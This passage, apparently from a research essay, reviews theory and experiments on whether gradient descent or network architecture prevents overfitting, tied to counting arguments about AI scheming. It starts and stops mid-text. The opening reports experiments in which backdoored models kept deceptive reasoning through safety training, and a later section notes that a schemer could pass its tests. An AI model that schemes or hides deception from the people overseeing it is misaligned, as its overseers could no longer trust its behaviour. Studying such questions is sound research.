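Commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* debated whether training would remove deception that had already arisen. Hubinger cited experiments in which his group trained models to misbehave in response to a cue. Safety training, which also used gradient updates, left the models' deceptive reasoning in place, and training on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour made that reasoning more deceptive. A critic replied that the group had planted the behaviour directly, and that deception a model developed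 on its own, as a means to some other goal, might occupy a different place in the network and be easier to remove. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a forecast, but the experiments do show that gradient training is not guaranteed to remove existing deception.

### Kinds of training that share an optimiser

Some critics of counting arguments distinguish safe from risky training on grounds unrelated to the optimiser. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Alex Turner (2024) rejected the idea that scaling up today's methods would produce schemers by default. He meant pretraining a network to predict text, followed by light reinforcement learning from human feedback. One commenter agreed with the direction of this claim but put the probability of scheming closer to 5 per cent than 0.1 per cent, which he did not find very reassuring.

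Another commenter asked about a different regime, in which developers train a powerful system for an extremely long time on varied tasks, rewarding only the outcome, until it learns to pursue outcomes in all kinds of circumstances. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce agency, possibly of a broad kind. It was not obvious to him that disaster would follow, but he thought this regime more dangerous than pretraining. Developers would normally use a variant of SGD for both, so the SGD premise leaves open how much of each a transformative system would receive.

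## Mathematical results on whether gradient descent prevents overfitting

Whether transformative AI is trained with SGD matters for overfitting only to the extent that SGD itself makes networks generalise. If it does, a different training method might lead to overfitting. But if most of the weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, almost any method of finding such settings would avoid overfitting. Mathematicians have proved results in support of each possibility, mostly for models far simpler than the networks used in practice.

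### What training draws from

The addition experiment ruled out a uniform draw over functions but did not show which distribution training draws from. In comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger defended his alternative, which is to count strings of bits. This favours simple functions because they leave more bits free to vary.

Belrose objected that giving more weight to short programs is not indifference. Hubinger replied that it follows from indifference about the value of each bit. If each bit is the result of a fair coin toss, a given 20-bit program turns up with probability 2^−20 and a given 50-bit one with probability 2^−50. Both had a point, but the choice of what to be indifferent about needs its own justification, as it does with Bertrand's chords.

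Belrose thought programs were the wrong thing to count, because deep learning searches over the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, not over programs of varying length. Hubinger said he would be happy to count weight settings, but that nobody understood them well enough to do it. Belrose thought the correct measure was the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights, and she would not call an argument based on it a counting argument.

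Belrose and Hubinger nearly agreed on the measure but disagreed about what it would show. Belrose challenged Hubinger to derive his conclusion about schemers from the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of the functions that very wide networks compute when their weights are random. Hubinger liked the idea but thought it would be hard to get from properties at that level to something like deception. Neither of them did the calculation.

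Steven Byrnes argued that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are equivalent. Suppose it takes 20 bits to write "the goal is" and 30 more to name a particular goal. Of the 50-bit strings that begin with "the goal is", about a billion (2^30) name some goal, and one names helpfulness. Counting strings therefore makes an arbitrary goal about a billion times as likely as helpfulness. A preference for short programs gives the same ratio. It assigns a weight of 2^−20 to a 20-bit program that takes its goal from whatever random bits come next, and 2^−50 to a 50-bit program that spells out helpfulness. Byrnes added that neither argument predicts overfitting. He accepted that a preference for fast programs would count against scheming, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, though he thought this effect might be tiny.

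Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, asked what counting the possible functions adds to the argument once they are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is within about 0.03 of 0.6. Davis granted that a more sophisticated counting argument might succeed. But it would have to explain why the simplest function that fits the training data is misaligned, and the number of alternatives doesn't explain that.

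Davis seems right about this. Byrnes's equivalence is exact for strings of random bits, but it carries over to neural networks only if random weights behave like random bits. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how SGD is supposed to select for it. The mathematics is more definite on the second point. A preference for some functions can come from the optimiser (the implicit bias of gradient descent) or from how the network turns weights into functions (its architectural bias).

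### The implicit bias of gradient descent

Gradient descent can be biased toward one solution over another even when both have zero loss. Take a linear model with two weights, which outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example with input (1, 2) and correct answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−95, 50). On the new input (2, 1), these three predict 4, 10 and −140.

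The gradient of the squared error is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2), so every step moves the weights in the direction of the input, (1, 2), or in the opposite direction. Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent goes to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the distance to (1, 2) each time. It never reaches (5, 0), because (5, 0) is not on that path.

The same reasoning works for any number of weights and examples. In a linear model, every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain a weighted sum of those inputs. Let w be the solution that gradient descent reaches and w + v any other solution. Both give the same outputs on the training inputs, so v is at right angles to every one of those inputs, and therefore to w. By Pythagoras,

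‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

The norm of w, written ‖w‖, is its length as an arrow from the origin. Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the solution with the smallest norm. In the example, the squared norms of the three solutions are 5, 25 and 11,525. SGD reaches the same solution if it converges, because the gradient of a batch is a weighted sum of the inputs in that batch.

A small norm limits both how much the output can change when the input changes slightly and how much data the model needs. In learning theory, the capacity of a class of models measures how freely it can fit arbitrary labels, and classes with greater capacity need more examples. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) note in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* that, under standard conditions on the data, linear predictors with norm at most B have a capacity of B². This capacity does not depend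 on the number of weights, so a model can have far more weights than examples and still generalise if its norm is small.

This preference helps only on problems that suit it. If the correct rule were to ignore the second input and multiply the first by 5, the right prediction for (2, 1) would be 10, and gradient descent would get it wrong. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, which Gerbelot and colleagues set out, every learning method has such failures. For any method that learns from m examples, there is a yes-or-no problem with a perfect solution on which the method's expected error is at least

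1/2 − m/(2|X|)

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With 1,000 examples and 100 million possible inputs this comes to 0.499995, about as bad as tossing a coin.

The preference also depends on details that the term "gradient descent" doesn't specify. The table shows the results of fitting the same training example in five ways.

| Training method | Final weights | Prediction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
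| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Gradient descent from (4, −2) | (5, 0) | 10 |
| Gradient descent from (−96, 48) | (−95, 50) | −140 |
| Adam from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 |
| Gradient descent on a and b, where w₁ = a² and w₂ = b², from near zero | (0.00, 2.50) | 2.5 |

In the second and third rows, the starting weights have a component at right angles to the input. Gradient descent never changes that component, so it remains at the end of training. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size. The gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, but the division removes this factor of two, so both weights grow at the same rate.

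The last row uses ordinary gradient descent but a different architecture. The gradient for a is proportional to a, and the gradient for b is proportional to 2b. Both therefore grow exponentially from tiny starting values, but b grows at twice the rate and fits the example while a is still close to zero. Gerbelot and colleagues analyse a family of networks of this kind and find that the loss function, the scale of the starting weights and the depth of the network all change the implicit bias.

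Adam counts as a variant of SGD, so assuming that transformative AI will be trained with SGD does not determine which of these solutions training will find. Large networks trained with Adam also generalise, which suggests that they can avoid overfitting without finding the solution with exactly the smallest norm.

Classification works a little differently, because the usual loss never reaches zero. Suppose each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. The margin of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Once the model gets every example right, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge.

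Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear classifier can separate the two classes and the learning rate is small enough, w/‖w‖ converges to the direction of the smallest-norm weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. These weights define the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples. The nearest examples determine the direction because an example's effect on the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin. An example with a margin of 10 has about 1/150 the effect of one with a margin of 5.

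Unlike the smallest-norm result, the maximum-margin result holds from any starting weights. But the direction of the weights converges very slowly. Its error shrinks roughly as 1/ln t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

Both results show that an optimiser can be the only reason a model generalises, since nothing else in a linear model distinguishes (1, 2) from (−95, 50). But both are about linear models, and a deep network's architecture might already favour good solutions.

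### The architecture's own preferences

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes a neural network as two spaces with a map between them. The parameter space contains every possible setting of the weights, the function space contains every function the network can express, and the parameter-function map assigns each setting the function it produces. Many settings can produce the same function.

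A network with a single unit is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero. Each of b, w₁ and w₂ can be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 weight settings. The two inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions.

| Function | Weight settings |
|---|---|
| Always "no" | 12 |
| Always "yes" | 4 |
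| Eleven others, such as "yes if both inputs are 1" | 1 each |
| Three others, such as "yes if exactly one input is 1" | 0 |

The function "always no" has a probability of 1 in 16 if every function is equally likely, but 12 in 27 if the weights are drawn at random.

Suppose the training data are two examples, (0, 0) and (1, 0), both with the answer "no". Four functions fit, so picking one of them at random gives "always no" with a probability of 25 per cent. But 15 weight settings fit, and 12 of them compute "always no", so picking a setting at random gives it with a probability of 80 per cent. Guess and Check is a training method that draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. It uses no gradients, so any tendency to favour some functions comes from the architecture and the distribution of the weights. The volume hypothesis is the claim that, among weights that fit the training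 data, those that generalise well fill most of the space. In this example it is true if the correct rule is "always no" and false if the correct rule is to repeat the second input, because only one of the 15 settings does that.

Adding weights to a model does not always let it compute more functions. If a model multiplies its input by a thousand weights in turn, only the product of the weights affects the output, and one training example with a non-zero input is enough to determine that product. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi constructs deep models, both linear and non-linear, whose number of weights can grow to infinity while the training set stays very small, even a single example. He observes that the weight settings of deep models fall into large equivalence classes, where all the settings in a class compute the same function. This undercuts the old rule that a model should not have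 more parameters than data points.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues proposed that real networks have a strong architectural bias towards simple functions. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes work from the paper *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, develops the idea for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The thesis finds that

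P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f))

where P(f) is the probability that randomly chosen weights compute the function f, and K(f) is the complexity of f, roughly the number of bits in its shortest description.

The exponent a depends on the spread of the starting weights. When the spread is small, a is 1. When it is large, a falls below 1 and the network is in what physicists call a chaotic regime. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. With a = 1, the number of functions and the probability of each one cancel out, so complex functions do not outweigh simple ones. With a = 0.9, the total probability of functions of complexity K can grow as 2^(0.1K), which favours complexity 1,000 over complexity 10 by a factor of 2^99. Mingard finds that chaotic networks generalise poorly. An appendix covers the extreme case of infinitely deep chaotic networks with a certain activation (the function each unit applies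 to its output), whose random weights give a uniform distribution over functions. For such a network, the premise behind the counting argument for overfitting would be true, so whether that argument fails depends on the particular network and cannot be settled by logic alone.

The architecture may not fully explain the preference for simple functions in Mingard's networks either. In a simplified network, weight decay (the penalty on large weights) strengthened this preference and significantly improved generalisation. Mingard also finds that stochastic optimisers approximate random sampling for wide networks, but the approximation breaks down when a network learns its own internal features, an ability many researchers consider the main strength of deep learning.

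### A bound for Guess and Check

Guess and Check provably generalises if random weights are likely enough to compute the correct function. Let p be the probability that a random draw of weights computes the correct function, let n be the number of training examples, and call a function bad if its error rate on new examples is above ε.

1. A bad function gets each training example right with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits all n with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
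2. Averaged over possible training sets, a random draw is therefore both bad and consistent with the data with probability below e^(−εn).
3. The correct function always fits the data, so a random draw fits with probability at least p.
4. Guess and Check returns a random draw from those that fit. The chance that it returns a bad function is therefore below e^(−εn)/p.

Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

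error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/n

Suppose p = 2^−100, δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000. Then ln(1/p) is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the error is at most about 7 per cent. A thousand examples are enough even though the correct function turns up once in about 10^30 draws, because p enters the bound only through its logarithm. The bound does not depend on the number of weights.

The bound also shows what was wrong with a uniform draw in the addition example. If all functions were equally likely, p would be 1 in 10^430,100,828. With 992 examples, the bound on the error would be about a million, which is meaningless because the error cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error below 10 per cent with 99 per cent confidence would require p to be at least 1 in 10^41. That is still tiny, but a strong preference for simple functions could make p that large.

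The bound assumes that the training examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new ones, that their labels are free of errors, that the network can represent the correct function, and that the method draws weights at random until they fit. Nobody knows p for a realistic task. Mingard's formula does not supply it, because the formula puts an upper limit on the probability of a function and the bound requires a lower limit.

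The bound also does not rule out scheming, because a schemer that passes its tests does not count as bad in the first step. If Hubinger is right that most weight settings produce schemers, Guess and Check would usually find a schemer with an excellent test score.

SGD does not draw weights at random, but most of the guarantee would still apply if SGD only loosely matched Guess and Check. Suppose that, for any training set, SGD returns each function at most M times as often as Guess and Check does. SGD is then at most M times as likely to return a bad function, which adds ln(M)/n to the bound. Even if M were 2^50, about a million billion, the bound in the example would rise only from 7 to 11 per cent.

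Louis (2024), who supervised Mingard's thesis, reports a similar conjecture that the architecture's bias is so large that moderate departures from random sampling hardly matter. He describes a related bound that is proven only for random sampling but also predicts the errors of SGD-trained image classifiers fairly well. This would be surprising if the optimiser were an important source of bias. Wilson goes further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that bounds of this general type, which predate deep learning, explain why neural networks generalise, and that the explanation doesn't require anything unique to them.

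If this view is right, the SGD premise matters much less for overfitting than Belrose's reply to AviS implies. Developers could replace SGD with another method, and the new networks would generalise about as well as the old ones unless the developers deliberately searched for bad solutions, as Goldstein's group did.

### Width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves one theorem against this view and one for it. It studies matrix factorisation, a simplified problem that theorists often study in place of neural networks.

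The task is to recover a grid of numbers from a few measurements. Suppose five people rate five films, and each rating is the person's generosity multiplied by the film's appeal. Ten numbers then determine all 25 ratings. Such a grid is called a rank-one matrix, and a low-rank matrix is the sum of a few such grids. The learner sees 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the ratings, and has to work out all 25 ratings. Infinitely many grids fit the measurements, because 15 measurements cannot determine an arbitrary grid of 25 numbers.

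The learner represents the grid as a product of weight matrices,

W = W_d σ(W_(d−1) ⋯ σ(W_1))

where the depth d is the number of matrices, the width k is the size of the inner ones, and σ is the activation. With a linear activation, σ changes nothing and W is a plain product. The training loss measures how well W matches the measurements. The generalisation loss measures how well it matches the true grid on the ten independent combinations of ratings that the measurements leave out.

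The first theorem shows that as the width k grows to infinity, the probability that Guess and Check generalises well approaches the probability for a single random draw that ignores the training data. If the weights come from a normal distribution, the gap between the two probabilities is at most proportional to 1/√k, so quadrupling the width halves this upper bound.

The reason is the central limit theorem. In a two-layer linear network, each entry of W is a sum of k random terms, and as k grows the entries behave increasingly like independent draws from a normal distribution. The measured combinations then carry no information about the unmeasured ones, as with the random answer sheets for addition. Here the problem arises from drawing weights at random, so counting weight settings instead of functions does not always avoid predicting overfitting.

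Gradient descent does well on the same problem. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, in two-layer linear networks, gradient descent from small random weights recovers the true grid with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Intuitively, W is a product of weights, so from a small start the parts of W that fit strong patterns in the data grow much faster than the parts that fit weak ones, just as b outgrew a in the two-weight example. Alexander and colleagues believe the two theorems together give the first proven case in which gradient descent generalises and Guess and Check does not.

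In matrix factorisation, extra width destroys the useful bias of random weights, but gradient descent still generalises. Wider networks could therefore perform better because of the optimiser. This is an alternative to the explanation given by a commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, who argued that larger networks must be more biased towards simplicity because they generalise better.

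The second theorem is about depth, and it supports the view that the architecture helps prevent overfitting. As the depth d grows, the probability that Guess and Check fits the measurements but misses the true grid falls to zero at least as fast as 1/d. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying the matrices compounds the difference. If every matrix stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the ratio would pass 3,000 after twenty matrices. A long product is therefore almost always close to rank one. The theorem assumes that the true grid also has rank one, so nearly every deep network that fits the measurements is close to the right answer.

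The conditions of the two theorems differ.

| | Width theorem | Depth theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Any standard one with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as linear or tanh | Linear only |
| True grid | Any low-rank matrix | Rank one, with norm 1 |
| Measurements | No special condition | Must roughly preserve the size of every matrix of rank two or less |
| Random weights | Symmetric around zero, scaled down as width grows | Normally distributed, then rescaled so that the product has norm 1 |

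The width theorem does not cover the popular ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It also fixes how closely the weights must fit the training data, so it does not rule out that, at any given width, a much stricter standard would make Guess and Check generalise. Alexander and colleagues prove a version without this gap under stronger assumptions. Both theorems contain unspecified constants, so neither gives the width or depth at which its effect begins. The depth theorem also uses a favourable target, a rank-one grid, which is what deep random products tend to produce. It offers no guarantee for a grid of rank two.

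Experiments on five-by-five grids matched the theorems. Guess and Check generalised worse as networks got wider, until it did no better than chance. It generalised better as they got deeper, and approached gradient descent's performance at ten layers. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth with linear and tanh activations, and somewhat less well with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that the theorems do not cover. The researchers stopped at ten layers because gradient descent became too slow beyond that.

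Applied loosely to the SGD premise, the width theorem suggests that replacing SGD could hurt generalization substantially in networks much wider than they are deep, while the depth theorem suggests that it would do little harm in networks much deeper than they are wide. Large language models are much wider than they are deep. GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers and is 12,288 units wide. But neither theorem covers the transformer's combination of non-linear activations, connections that skip layers and rescaling between layers. Guess and Check is also an extreme alternative to SGD, since it adds no bias of its own toward particular weights among those that fit. A gradient-free method that starts from small weights and improves them gradually might share much of gradient descent's bias, and the width theorem would not apply to it.

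## Experiments that fit the same networks without gradient descent

The theorems apply to simplified models, so they don't settle whether the optimiser or the architecture matters more in an ordinary network. Researchers have tested this by fitting the same network to the same training data with and without gradient descent. If both versions do equally well on new data, the architecture explains the generalisation, but if the version fitted without gradients does much worse, gradient descent explains much of it.

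### Solutions that fit the training data and fail on new data

The comparison is useful only because some networks that fit their training data do badly on new data, as two experiments show. In one, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, the images were labelled at random, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues note in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) that this took only moderately more computation than fitting the correct labels. SGD can therefore reach solutions that memorise, and it does so when the data contain nothing else to learn.

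The other experiment is the one by Goldstein's group, which deliberately trained networks to fail. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, call this "poisoning". Besides the training set, they took a poison set of further examples from the same distribution and minimised

(1 − β) × (average of −log p over the training set) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set)

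where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is small only when the network is confident that the correct label is wrong. In a network with enough weights, gradient descent brings both terms close to zero.

Belrose and Pope quote test accuracies of below 53 per cent for poisoned networks and 98.5 per cent for ordinary SGD. These figures come from a toy problem in which points of two classes lie in a spiral. The effect also appears on photographs of house numbers, where a poisoned network scored 28.2 per cent on the test set and a normally trained one 97.1 per cent, although both classified every training image correctly. The two runs used the same architecture and starting weights, and the same settings except for β.

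Huang and colleagues also held the optimiser fixed and changed the model. They used SGD to train two models on 50,000 small photographs. One was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 269,722 weights, and the other was a linear model with a similar number, 298,369. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but the network scored 92 per cent on new photographs and the linear model 49 per cent. SGD alone therefore does not guarantee good generalisation.

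They then held a network fixed and changed the optimiser, using eleven gradient methods and two that they class as non-gradient. All thirteen generalised far better than the linear model. This is good evidence that networks can generalise without plain SGD. It is weaker evidence that they can generalise without gradients, because only two of the methods were non-gradient, and one of those still picks each step by solving a small optimisation problem.

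### Whether regularisation prevents overfitting

Some people object that neither SGD nor the architecture prevents overfitting, because developers rely on weight decay, dropout, distorted training images and early stopping, and discard networks that do badly on held-out examples. On this view, SGD would overfit if developers ran it to convergence without these measures.

The earlier finding that weight decay and distorted images added only about three points of test accuracy already counts against most of this. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) left out weight decay, distorted images and elaborate learning rate schedules. They averaged over all the networks that reached zero training error, rather than selecting those that did best on new data. SGD still averaged 96.3 per cent test accuracy on a task with only 16 training images.

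Mingard and colleagues tested whether longer training does harm. They used Adagrad, a variant of SGD, to train a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and continued for 64 more passes through the data after the network classified every training example correctly. Its average error on new digits was 1.53 per cent, compared with 1.88 per cent for a network trained with plain SGD and stopped as soon as its training error reached zero. The optimisers differ, so this does not show that longer training helped, but there was no sign of the overfitting that the objection predicts.

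The noise from choosing batches at random might also keep SGD away from bad solutions. Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested this in 2022 by computing each gradient from the whole training set. According to Peleg and Hein, they found that full-batch gradient descent with explicit regularisation can perform about as well as SGD. So random batches are not essential, but the result gives the objection some support, because Geiping's group used regularisation to replace whatever the random batches had contributed.

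Regularisation therefore seems to improve generalisation without being the main reason for it, at least in small image tasks. Developers' trial and error could still matter, and its influence is harder to remove because any experiment with SGD needs a learning rate and a scale for the starting weights, and researchers learned from experience which values work. A dispute over Guess and Check shows how much one such choice can change the result.

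### Guess and Check with sixteen digits

Guess and Check samples evenly from the weights that fit the training data. The average test accuracy of many networks found this way therefore estimates how well a typical set of fitting weights generalises, without the influence of an optimiser.

Drawing random networks until one fits the data is too slow for all but tiny training sets. A random function classifies all n two-class examples correctly with probability 1/2^n, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. Random networks do not follow this formula exactly, but their chance of success also falls exponentially as n grows.

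Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who named the volume hypothesis, found that Guess and Check generalised about as well as SGD when they compared networks with similar loss. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that SGD's bias is a secondary effect.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the result to the starting weights. They fitted LeNet, a small image network, to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks that fit the images for each method. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang's group had, SGD scored 83.6 per cent on new images and Guess and Check scored 82.8 per cent. When they used a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD scored 96.3 per cent, but Guess and Check did not improve.

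Large starting weights hinder SGD because they produce large outputs, and so large margins between the outputs for the right and wrong classes. As with linear classifiers, an example's effect on the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin. At a margin of 20, the effect is less than a hundred-millionth of what it is at 0.2. SGD therefore nearly stops once it classifies every example correctly, even if some lie close to the boundary between the classes.

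Guess and Check is unaffected because LeNet uses the ReLU activation. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same positive number multiplies both outputs by that number, so the larger output stays larger and the classification does not change.

The correction reverses the conclusion for this task. Guess and Check, which samples weights at random, made errors on 17.2 per cent of new images, compared with 3.7 per cent for properly initialised SGD. Peleg and Hein also used SGD to further train networks that Guess and Check had found. Almost all of these networks improved, although they already fitted the training data perfectly. Weights that generalise as well as those SGD finds must therefore occupy a small part of the space of weights that fit the data, which contradicts the volume hypothesis.

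Random sampling overfit less than the counting argument predicts. If all functions that fit the 16 images were equally likely, accuracy on new images would be 50 per cent, but random weights that fit them got about five in six right. The architecture raises accuracy well above chance, and SGD raises it considerably further.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Making it wider improved SGD but left Guess and Check roughly unchanged. Making it deeper made Guess and Check worse, while SGD stayed level or also got worse. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. The depth result contrasts with the theorem on matrix factorisation, in which extra layers helped random sampling, but that theorem covered only linear networks with an especially suitable target. Peleg and Hein expect depth to help when there is more data.

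### Ten thousand training images

Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling on much larger training sets by estimating the result of random sampling instead of carrying it out. Their main experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits for training and 100 for testing, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. They treated each way of labelling the 100 test images as a separate function. There are 2^100 of these, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a network with enough weights can produce any of them while classifying every training image correctly.

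They trained the network a million times with SGD, from different starting weights, and counted how often each labelling appeared. For random sampling, they drew a million labellings from the neural network Gaussian process, the description of very wide random networks that Belrose and Hubinger had discussed.

SGD and random sampling gave very similar results. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. A few dozen labellings made up 90 per cent of the results from each method. Only about 1 in 10^25 of all possible labellings has three errors or fewer, but the average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and slightly lower, at 1.61 per cent, for random sampling.

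Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for other networks and data, including clothing images and film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. With a much smaller training set of 301 radar measurements of the ionosphere, Adam instead had the lower error, at 4.59 per cent compared with 5.41 per cent for random sampling. They conclude that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias, and that the optimiser, batch size and learning rate have smaller effects.

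Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process is an exact description of random networks only at infinite width. Mingard and colleagues cite a study that sampled networks of ordinary width and found larger differences from SGD. In his thesis, Mingard found that the match also fails when a network learns its own internal features. The result is good evidence about very wide, fairly simple networks, but it is not conclusive for others.

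### Which architectures favour simple functions

If random weights often generalise, something in the architecture must favour suitable functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in untrained networks. They gave each network random weights, recorded its output over a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern, for instance by how well it compressed.

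Almost all the ReLU networks produced simple patterns, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with tanh or sine activations produced much more complex patterns as their depth or weights increased. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, and connections that skip layers both favoured simplicity. Multiplying internal values together, as attention in transformers does, favoured complexity.

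Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for simple functions, in which the weights set the strengths of waves of different frequencies. With random weights, its output looked like noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but the network proved practically useless. When Teney and colleagues repeated the Chiang group's experiment with it, random weights that fitted the training data no longer generalised. Whether Guess and Check succeeds on a task can therefore depend on the architecture.

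A preference for simplicity helps only if the right answer is simple. Teney and colleagues trained networks to judge whether the sum of several whole numbers leaves a small remainder when divided by a fixed number. The smaller the divisor, the faster the answer alternates as the sum grows. In the harder versions of the task, ReLU networks learned the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations succeeded once the researchers adjusted the scale of their internal values.

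The architecture can also affect which of two rules a network learns when both fit the data. In another experiment, images of handwritten digits had a coloured band whose intensity matched the digit, so a network could answer correctly from either the digit or the colour. As with the coin in CoinRun, the training data did not distinguish the intended rule from the alternative. Networks strongly biased towards simple functions relied on the colour, while those with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations at an intermediate scale made more use of the digit.

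The only test on a language model used GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI. Teney and colleagues gave it random weights and one random word fragment, then had it generate 100 more. Across 1,000 repetitions, the sequences were fairly repetitive and easy to compress, and changing the activation function changed how compressible they were. Untrained transformers evidently have some bias toward simple output, but this is far from showing that the bias explains how well transformers learn language.

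Teney and colleagues suggest that parts such as ReLU became popular because researchers collectively searched for architectures that work on real data. If they are right, AviS's point about selection applies to the architecture at least as much as to SGD, and developers who changed the training method but kept the architecture would retain much of the benefit.

### The volume around a trained network

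Huang and colleagues attribute the rarity of bad solutions to the small volume of weight space they occupy. The weights of a good solution can usually change a fair amount before the training loss rises, whereas small changes to a poisoned solution are enough to make it misclassify training examples. Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so modest differences in width become enormous differences in volume. In a network with 10,000 weights, a region that is 1 per cent narrower than another in every direction has a volume smaller by a factor of more than 10^43.

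In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) added wrongly labelled examples to the training data from two standard image datasets. The resulting solutions still fitted the original examples but had much smaller volumes, even when the added examples equalled only about 3 per cent of the original training set.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and move its weights in a random direction until its behaviour changes by a set amount. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume of the region of weights within that limit. Random sampling easily misses the few directions in which the region extends furthest, so they use information that Adam collects during training to favour directions in which it is likely to extend far.

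In an image network with 3.4 million weights, they found that the poisoned version had the larger volume until about 30,000 training steps but ended with the smaller one. The loss on ordinary held-out images and the loss on the poison set also diverged strongly at around 30,000 steps.

They also estimated the chance that randomly drawing starting weights for Pythia 31M, a small language model, would produce the trained model or one that behaves almost identically. The estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is about 39 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights, more than the 32 bits typically used to store a number at standard precision. The estimate could be too low, since the method tends to understate volumes, or the trained weights could lie far from where random draws usually fall. Either way, Guess and Check is not a feasible way to find a useful language model.

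Scherlis and Belrose think their results are broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis but say that confirming any specific version will take more research. They think its strongest version, in which training samples exactly in proportion to volume and fit, is probably false. In the version they favour, volume determines which region training ends up in, but not where in that region. They also suggest that Adam and similar methods partly undo the architecture's bias towards simple functions, which might explain why these methods often generalise worse than plain SGD. If so, even switching between variants of SGD changes the bias.

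Measurements around individual networks are also not enough to estimate the probability that random weights overfit. That probability depends on the total volume of all bad regions, which is their average size multiplied by their number. Huang and colleagues found bad solutions close to every point they checked along the path of SGD. Bad regions could be small and still fill most of the space if there were enough of them, so researchers also need to estimate total volumes.

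### Counting solutions with a random walk

Two recent studies estimate volumes of weights with methods from statistical physics, where researchers often need to know how many arrangements of a system have a given energy. The first is *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang and colleagues, 2026), where entropy means the logarithm of such a volume. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that in many of the models Yang's group studied, most weights with a low training loss generalised at least as well as those found by carefully optimised SGD. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had reported a similar result for a smaller network, in which the most common kind of solution had higher test accuracy than typically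 trained ones.

Peleg and Hein's comparisons used at most 32 training examples, far fewer than the studies favouring the volume hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues noticed this difference, so they repeated the comparison with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

To make counting possible, they used networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks, a number with 22,866 digits. They sorted these networks into cells by training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, and used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks in each cell. The algorithm works as follows:

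1. Set the estimate of g to 1 in every cell, and start with some network.
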